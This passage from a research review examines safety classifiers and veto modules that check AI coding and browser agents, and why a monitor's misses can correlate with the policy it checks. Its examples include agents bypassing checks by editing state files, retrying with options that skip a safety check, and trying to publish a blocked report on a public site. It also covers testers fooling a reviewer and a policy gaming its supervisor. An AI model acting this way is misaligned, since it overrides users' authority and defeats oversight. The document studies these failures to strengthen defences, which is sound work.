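The first independent test produced a much less favourable result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. The requests covered four tasks: deleting old branches of code, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the user's authority (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

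Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the overall counts. Combined with the percentages in the paper, they show how the misses arose:

| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, missed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped the classifier | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
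| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode doesn't check every action, which explains part of the gap between this result and Anthropic's 17%. It lets agents edit project files without a check, on the assumption that dangerous actions will mostly be shell commands. In this test, the usual command for a job was sometimes unavailable, so the agent achieved the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. The problem was worst when the task was to remove stored files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the unauthorised actions.

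The classifier missed 70.3% even of the actions it checked, so coverage can't explain most of the gap. The type of task probably matters more. Anthropic's 52 cases came from real sessions in which someone had recognised that an action was wrong. Ji and colleagues placed authorised and unauthorised targets side by side and left the boundary vague, which tests the judgement about consent that Anthropic had identified as the classifier's main weakness.

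The pattern of errors fits that explanation. Auto mode missed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions when the request concerned a single object, and 77.6% when it covered the broadest group. It also blocked 34.8% of authorised actions in shared, high-risk environments, but only 9.2% in low-risk ones. The classifier seems to have responded more to signs that a command was drastic than to whether the user had authorised it.

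Version differences are a poor explanation for the gap with the March figures, because Anthropic's classifier and the agent in the stress test both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. They may matter more for the comparison with August. By then, Anthropic had given the classifier extra information about code repositories, and by November it was running on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. Most edits to project files still skipped the check.

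More than half of the actions in the stress test were unauthorised, so its miss rate doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. Another Claude model judged whether each action was authorised, and people verified its answers. The requests were ambiguous enough that reasonable people might disagree about some cases.

### Commands that hide what they do

A veto module can also miss a danger because the command doesn't reveal it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks the agent to remove temporary files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes a standard command, `make clean && make`. A file in the project determines what this deletes. In one folder the command removes only temporary files, while in another it deletes the source code and its entire history.

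The same problem affects human reviewers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that 31 involved approval requests that didn't tell the user enough about what the command would do.

Wu and colleagues built a module called Caper that runs each command before deciding whether to allow it. Caper takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, disconnects the workspace from the network and runs the command. A separate model receives a short report of what changed and any attempts to read passwords or contact other computers. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason for the block.

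To test this, the researchers created 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote an important file. Each had a safe twin with the same request and command, but a tool that did no harm. They gave the same model different kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 18 of 102 | 63 of 102 |
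| The same, plus the effects the model predicted | 4 of 102 | 63 of 102 |
| The same, plus the effects Caper observed | 8 of 102 | 1 of 102 |

Predicting the effects made the model more cautious but no better at recognising the safe twins. Observing the effects reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one kind only by increasing the other.

With auto mode in place of Caper, 64 of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 73 when nothing checked the agent. On a second benchmark of 682 more varied tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no check, 14.8% with auto mode and 6.7% with Caper.

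These figures don't measure the product that Anthropic sells. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a Chinese model as the agent, and compared it with their own invention, Caper. The unchecked agent also ran in different software. In a fairer comparison, replacing only the classifier in Claude Code with Caper reduced harm from 14.8% to 10.0% on the varied tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on those with hidden dangers.

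Testing a command by running it first works only if its effects stay inside the workspace. Caper can restore a deleted file but can't recall a sent message, so it has to block network traffic during the test. Each test also covers only one run, and a program that behaves well then might behave differently later.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google uses a veto module that receives even less information than auto mode's classifier. Its Chrome browser includes an agent that can click, type and shop on a user's behalf. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks each action the agent proposes. The Critic receives only metadata describing the action, never the unfiltered content of the web page. It vetoes any action that doesn't serve the user's stated goal.

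This keeps text on a malicious page from reaching the Critic directly. Parker acknowledges that the Critic has less context than the agent but argues that its job is simpler, since it only has to approve or reject. After a veto, the Critic sends feedback to the agent, which makes a new plan. The agent can return control to the user if it fails repeatedly.

Chrome combines the Critic with other protections. It asks the user before opening certain sensitive sites, such as banks, and the agent is meant to pause before it completes a purchase or sends a message. Another component limits the agent to websites relevant to the task. These protections could catch some of what the Critic misses, but they also make it hard to tell from ordinary use how much the Critic contributes.

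Parker gives no false-positive or false-negative rate for the Critic, and neither does *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026), a later account of the same design. The Critic is therefore an example of how to isolate a veto module, but not yet evidence that the isolation works. Wu and colleagues' results suggest testing whether a description of an action is enough to separate dangerous cases from harmless ones that look the same.

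### What agents do after a block

A block protects the user only if the agent's next attempt is safer. In auto mode, a persistent agent can make three attempts before Claude Code asks a person. If its errors were independent, a classifier with a 17% miss rate would let at least one of the three through 43% of the time.

Anthropic's incident log contains examples of agents responding to ordinary obstacles in worrying ways. After a safety check stopped one agent from installing new software, the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. Another agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked that attempt, and the agent asked the user what to do.

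Controlled tests of Claude Code are more reassuring. In 15 runs reported in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a network address refused the agent's requests. Each time, Claude Code stopped and reported the problem without trying another route. With so few runs, the true rate of workarounds could still be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI has published similar evidence about Codex, its coding agent. Codex works inside a restricted area, and a separate reviewing model checks requests to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration in which 10,000 actions produced 720 such requests. The reviewer denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. Such modules can also be defeated. Trębacz and colleagues found that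 testers could mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

Agents cope less well with blocks that come without an explanation. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 combinations of model and software on 89 programming tasks, using computers with strict security settings. Forbidden actions failed with only an ordinary error message. Some agents tried again, some looked for another route and some gave up.

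Success rates were between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points lower than on unrestricted computers, and the average task cost between 16% and 167% more. Most of the additional failures came from agents that ran out of time or gave wrong answers, and few came from agents that stopped early. The settings made seven of the tasks impossible, so some of the drop in success was unavoidable.

Giving the agent a clear reason for a veto seems to help. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Caper blocked a database update because it would also have deleted data. The agent then read the script, made a backup and ran only the part the user needed. When a different system showed the agent what a command had changed and left the agent to undo any damage, 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks still ended in harm.

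A refusal can still be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends letting users reject either a single action or a whole approach. Without that distinction, an agent may look for another way to do something the user never wanted done. The recommendation draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115.

### How far auto mode resembles a threat circuit

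Auto mode's two stages have something in common with the brain's fast and slow responses to threats, but the order of events is different.

A mouse can start running before its cortex has finished processing the disc. In auto mode, by contrast, the first stage can't block anything by itself, and a command that raises an alarm waits for the second stage. The first stage is therefore more like a medical screening test than a reflex. Its speed saves computing, because most actions never need the slower check.

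The second stage also receives the same text as the first, with only the final instruction changed, so missing information affects both. The classifier and the agent may share errors, since both are usually Claude models. In the brain, some alarms have separate sensors, as the women who panicked after inhaling carbon dioxide showed.

The second stage can cancel an alarm but can't raise one, because it never examines the actions the first stage allows. The mouse's cortex can do both. It trains the vLGN to suppress escape from a harmless disc, and it is needed for some defences against approaching sounds.

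Auto mode checks actions as strictly late in a long session as it does at the start, which is an advantage over mice and people. But it may also keep blocking a harmless destination that a mouse would eventually learn to ignore, until someone adds that destination to the trusted list.

These tests raise the question of which actions a veto module should check and how much it should be able to find out about their effects. A low miss rate for shell commands offers little protection if the agent can do the same damage by editing a file.

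## Objections to reasoning from brains to machines

Engineers could make auto mode more like a threat circuit, for instance by giving its two stages different information, but several objections to the comparison would still apply. Some concern its account of the brain, and others concern the differences between an animal and an AI agent. The most important objection in practice is that two checks may miss the same dangers, which matters to engineers even if they set the brain comparison aside.

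### The brain is not a stack

The idea that the brain has an old alarm underneath a new planner owes much to the neuroscientist Paul MacLean. He divided the human brain into three "complexes", which he believed were both stages of evolution and semi-independent brains, each with its own intelligence and memory. If he was right, a cleverer planner evolved on top of an alarm that still worked, and a company that adds a veto module to a capable model is following a proven design.

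MacLean was wrong about the history of brain evolution. Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* points out that the earliest jawed fish already had basal ganglia, which he had assigned to the reptilian complex. According to the ethologist Enrique Font, in *Reptiles*, reptile brains have the same major subdivisions as those of other vertebrates. The midbrain has also kept evolving, as a difference between two species of deer mice suggests.

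The lower route may not be faster either. In the usual account, signals about visual threats reach the amygdala through the superior colliculus and the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, bypassing the cortex. Pessoa and Adolphs (2010), in *Emotion processing and the amygdala*, found little support for this in primates. Neurons in the monkey pulvinar respond 60 to 80 milliseconds after an image appears, while some in the frontal cortex respond after only 40 to 70. Damage to the colliculus barely changes the pulvinar's responses, but damage to the primary visual cortex abolishes them in the part that receives visual signals from the colliculus. Pessoa and Adolphs propose that visual information spreads along many routes at once, most of them through the cortex.

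In Scientific American's *The ‘Fight or Flight’ Idea Misses the Beauty*, Lisa Feldman Barrett doubts that brains have dedicated circuits for fighting or fleeing at all. Her laboratory used an unusually powerful scanner and found that PAG activity changed while people compared letters on a screen. She thinks the PAG constantly helps regulate the heart, lungs and other organs, and works harder under threat. In her view, the brain mainly predicts what is about to happen and prepares an action.

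The circuit experiments hold up despite these criticisms because they don't depend on the evolutionary story. Silencing inhibitory neurons in the dorsal PAG makes mice more likely to flee, however old those neurons are and whatever else the region does. Pessoa and Adolphs were also writing about the visual route to the amygdala in primates, whereas the mouse's main escape pathway runs from the colliculus to the PAG. They accept that in rats, sounds can reach the amygdala without passing through the cortex. Barrett's emphasis on prediction fits some of the mouse evidence, since mice track the direction of their shelter before any threat appears.

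The criticisms weaken the case for copying the brain's layout. We can't conclude that a veto module must work just because evolution put a defensive circuit beneath the cortex, or that a simple check is always faster than a complex one. If the periaqueductal gray (PAG) has many functions, damage to it is also an imperfect guide to what happens when a single-purpose module fails.

### Defensive reactions and felt fear

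The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine argued in *Using Neuroscience to Help Understand Fear and Anxiety* (2016) that one set of circuits produces defensive behaviour and the bodily changes that support it, while another produces the conscious feeling of fear. Researchers, they said, had been using one name for both. According to NIMH's *Circuitry for fearful feelings behavior untangled in anxiety disorders*, they believe that assuming a single fear circuit has held back treatments for anxiety.

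LeDoux (2022), in *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, argues that people inherited a "defensive survival circuit" from earlier animals, but that the cortex produces fear itself. If so, a mouse's flight from a disc doesn't show that the mouse is afraid, and engineers who give an agent "artificial fear" haven't built the part that the name refers to.

A veto module resembles the defensive circuit because it detects signs of danger and changes what happens next, without needing to feel anything. LeDoux thinks the ability to detect and respond to danger may even be older than nervous systems.

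Other neuroscientists disagree with LeDoux about where feelings come from. Jaak Panksepp held that basic feelings arise below the cortex, and some researchers think a single fear generator produces both the feeling and the defensive reaction. But *Affect before diagnosis* notes that LeDoux's side accepts that subcortical circuits drive behaviour. The dispute is therefore about consciousness, and engineers can build a veto module without settling it.

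The distinction matters more when interpreting human studies. S.M.'s low fear ratings in the pet shop described what she felt, while a rat's failure to flinch from the robot showed that a defensive reaction was missing. The rat's behavior is therefore better evidence about a circuit that resembles a veto module. Similarly, an agent's statement that a command looks risky is poor evidence about whether it will run the command, so tests should record which commands the agent runs.

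### One body and one fate

If a mouse's cortex wrongly suppresses its defensive circuits, a predator can kill the mouse, so natural selection works against brains that often make this mistake. Deleting a customer's database, by contrast, does not harm the AI policy that does it, and the policy's developers may have trained it mainly to finish tasks. The policy may also be much more capable than the module that checks it.

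The cortex's control over escape looks reassuring in a mouse, because training the vLGN to suppress flight from a harmless disc saves the animal much needless running. Auto GCAS lets pilots override it for a similar reason, and a pilot who wrongly cancels the pull-up risks their own life.

The same arrangement could be risky in an AI agent, because a policy that can train its own alarm might earn more reward by training the alarm not to respond to the policy's actions. Langlois and Everitt's inspection test showed that training for reward alone can produce a policy that games its supervisor, and the mouse experiments showed that learning can suppress an alarm quickly and for a long time. Developers therefore have good reason to keep the policy from influencing how the module learns.

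A difference in capability weakens the comparison less. The colliculus can detect an approaching object without the cortex's abilities because its job is narrower. Weaker language models can also correctly answer some questions that stronger ones get wrong. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on answers from smaller ones. They then looked at questions that the smaller model got right but the larger model got wrong when trained on the correct answers instead. The larger models trained on the smaller models' answers got 42% of those questions right, so they had learned something from the smaller ones.

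However, neither model in that experiment was hiding anything. The mouse experiments can't show how well a simple alarm would work against a planner that searches for ways around it, because a mouse's cortex doesn't deceive its midbrain. Measuring that requires tests with AI agents.

### Two checks that miss the same dangers

An animal's alarms have partly separate sensors, which is why the women without a working amygdala could still panic when they inhaled carbon dioxide. An AI monitor, by contrast, may come from the same model family as the policy, be trained on much of the same text, and take the same command as input.

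Suppose that either of two checks can block a command, so a dangerous command gets through only if both miss it. Each check misses a share p of dangerous commands, and their errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always miss the same commands. The share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two checks each miss 10% of dangerous commands and their errors are independent, 1% of those commands get past both. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7% get past both. The second check then misses 37% of the dangerous commands that get past the first, although it misses only 10% overall.

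| Correlation between errors | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 0.80% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 1.00% |

Correlation between the checks' misses matters more as the individual checks improve. With a correlation of 0.3, two checks that each miss 10% of cases will miss the same case 3.7 times as often as they would if their misses were independent. If each check misses 1%, they will miss the same case about 31 times as often.

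The two checks' errors can correlate even if the checks have no common origin. Suppose that 80% of dangerous commands are obvious and each check misses 2% of them, while 20% are obscure and each check misses 42% of them. Each check then misses 10% overall. Even if the checks err independently within each group, they jointly miss 3.6% of all dangerous commands, because both are more likely to miss the obscure ones.

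### Programs that fail together

Software engineers once hoped to make systems more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for part of an anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it. They then ran the programs on a million random tests.

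Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others passed more than 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If failures were independent, the expected number would be 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. The specification did not cause this mistake. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program and didn't show that voting never works.

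Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected. In the most common mistake, a program drew a circle through three points when it should have found the smallest circle that contained them.

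Using different agents didn't prevent shared mistakes. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same tests. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 68% of the groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures each, because voting can't correct a mistake that most of the programs share.

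### Similar errors across language models

Language models from different companies also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did accurate models from different companies.

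Goel and colleagues found the same trend in 130 models after adjusting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. A Qwen judge rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct, but on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. If a veto module makes the same mistakes as the policy, it may approve a dangerous command for the same reason the policy proposed it.

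Neither study gives a correlation that fits directly into the formula, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a module that misses a danger can make only one kind of error. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) does report correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Those figures probably overstate the problem for veto modules, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

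Copies of a single model have the most in common. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of a model each tried to interpret what a teammate was doing. With Claude models, all three were wrong at once 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. With GPT-5.4-mini, it was 3.5 times as often. Mixing models removed the errors specific to one model but not those caused by difficult cases.

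Developers may be able to choose a more useful mixture by comparing how models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed answers from 38 models separately and in pairs. If two texts share patterns, compressing them together saves space. For compressed lengths C(x) and C(y), and a joint length C(xy), the distance between the texts is

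(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y).

If the texts compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together, the distance is 50/120, or about 0.42. Tieman and Markou also corrected for character frequency, so that the measure reflected the order of the characters.

More distant pairs made fewer of the same mistakes on ten separate benchmarks. Chance-corrected agreement on wrong answers was 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would predict. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect. The result is a correlation across question-and-answer tests, so it doesn't show that choosing pairs this way would work for monitoring agents.

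### Measuring independence

The brain's alarms aren't fully independent either. The colliculus and the visual cortex both depend on the retina, so both can miss a well-camouflaged predator. Partial independence is still useful. Two checks that together miss 3.7% of dangerous commands are much better than one that misses 10%, as long as nobody relies on the 1% miss rate that full independence would give.

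A weaker second check can be the better choice if its misses are less correlated with those of the first. If the first check misses 10% of dangers, a second that also misses 10%, with a correlation of 0.3, leaves 3.7% undetected. One that misses 20%, with a correlation of 0.1, leaves 3.2%. Giving the second check different evidence may help more than using a different model. Caper, for example, observes what a command does, so it can catch a danger that no reader could find in the command's text.

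*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes how to measure the overlap in errors between a model that writes software and another that checks it. The same method would work for a policy and its veto module. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous command in 2% of tasks, and the module misses 10% of dangerous commands from other sources. If the errors are independent, a dangerous command should get through in 0.2% of tasks. If the true figure is 0.6%, the two fail together three times as often as expected. Engineers should measure this separately for each kind of danger, because a module might catch the policy's mistakes about deletion but make the same mistakes about permission.

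Testing can't show that two checks fail independently when failures must be extremely rare. Butler and Finelli made this argument about separately written programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. To show with 95% confidence that two checks both miss fewer than one danger in a million, engineers would need to run about three million dangerous test cases without both checks missing the same one.

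### Restraint inside the policy

Shared errors are one reason to doubt that restraint belongs in a separate module. A policy that correctly inferred what its user wanted wouldn't propose a harmful deletion. The policy has the full conversation and the results of its earlier commands, while auto mode's classifier receives only part of that information. The policy can also plan a safer route from the beginning, and restraint built into it applies to every action, including file edits that the classifier doesn't check.

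Neuroscientists who work on AI safety mostly look for ways to improve an agent's policy. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists eight ways neuroscience could help, none of which is to build a separate component that blocks actions. The eight include working out what goals and rewards shape the brain's learning, training AI through a sequence of challenges modelled on evolution, copying the robustness of animal senses, and using neuroscientists' methods to examine what happens inside a model.

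Mineault and colleagues recommend copying the brain selectively, because people start wars and misjudge outsiders. They consider the problems the brain solves and the methods it uses easier to copy than its detailed biology. By that standard, separating the estimate of danger from the threshold for acting on it is a better candidate for copying than the wiring between the colliculus and the PAG. But they admit that it is hard to predict which properties of the brain make it safe.

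One reason for a separate module is that an attacker who takes control of the policy also takes control of its restraint. Another is that models judge their own work leniently, even without an attacker. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to judge actions either in the conversation that produced them or in a new one. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a hidden malicious instruction when they judged it as their own earlier work.

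The bias also made models worse at telling working code from faulty code. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their score fell from 0.99 when they rated the code in a new conversation to 0.89 when they wrote and rated it in the same reply. More reasoning didn't reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias seems to come from the structure of the conversation. Running a check in a new conversation is therefore an easy way to make it more independent, even if the same model does both the work and the check, but it can't remove blind spots that come from training.

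Most developers will want both kinds of restraint, but the two affect each other. If better training makes dangerous proposals rarer, a larger share of the module's blocks will be false alarms. The module may then seem unnecessary, even though the remaining dangerous proposals are the ones the policy misclassifies as safe. A module built on a similar model could easily make the same error. Developers should therefore test the module on dangerous commands that the trained policy still proposes, as well as on examples from other sources.
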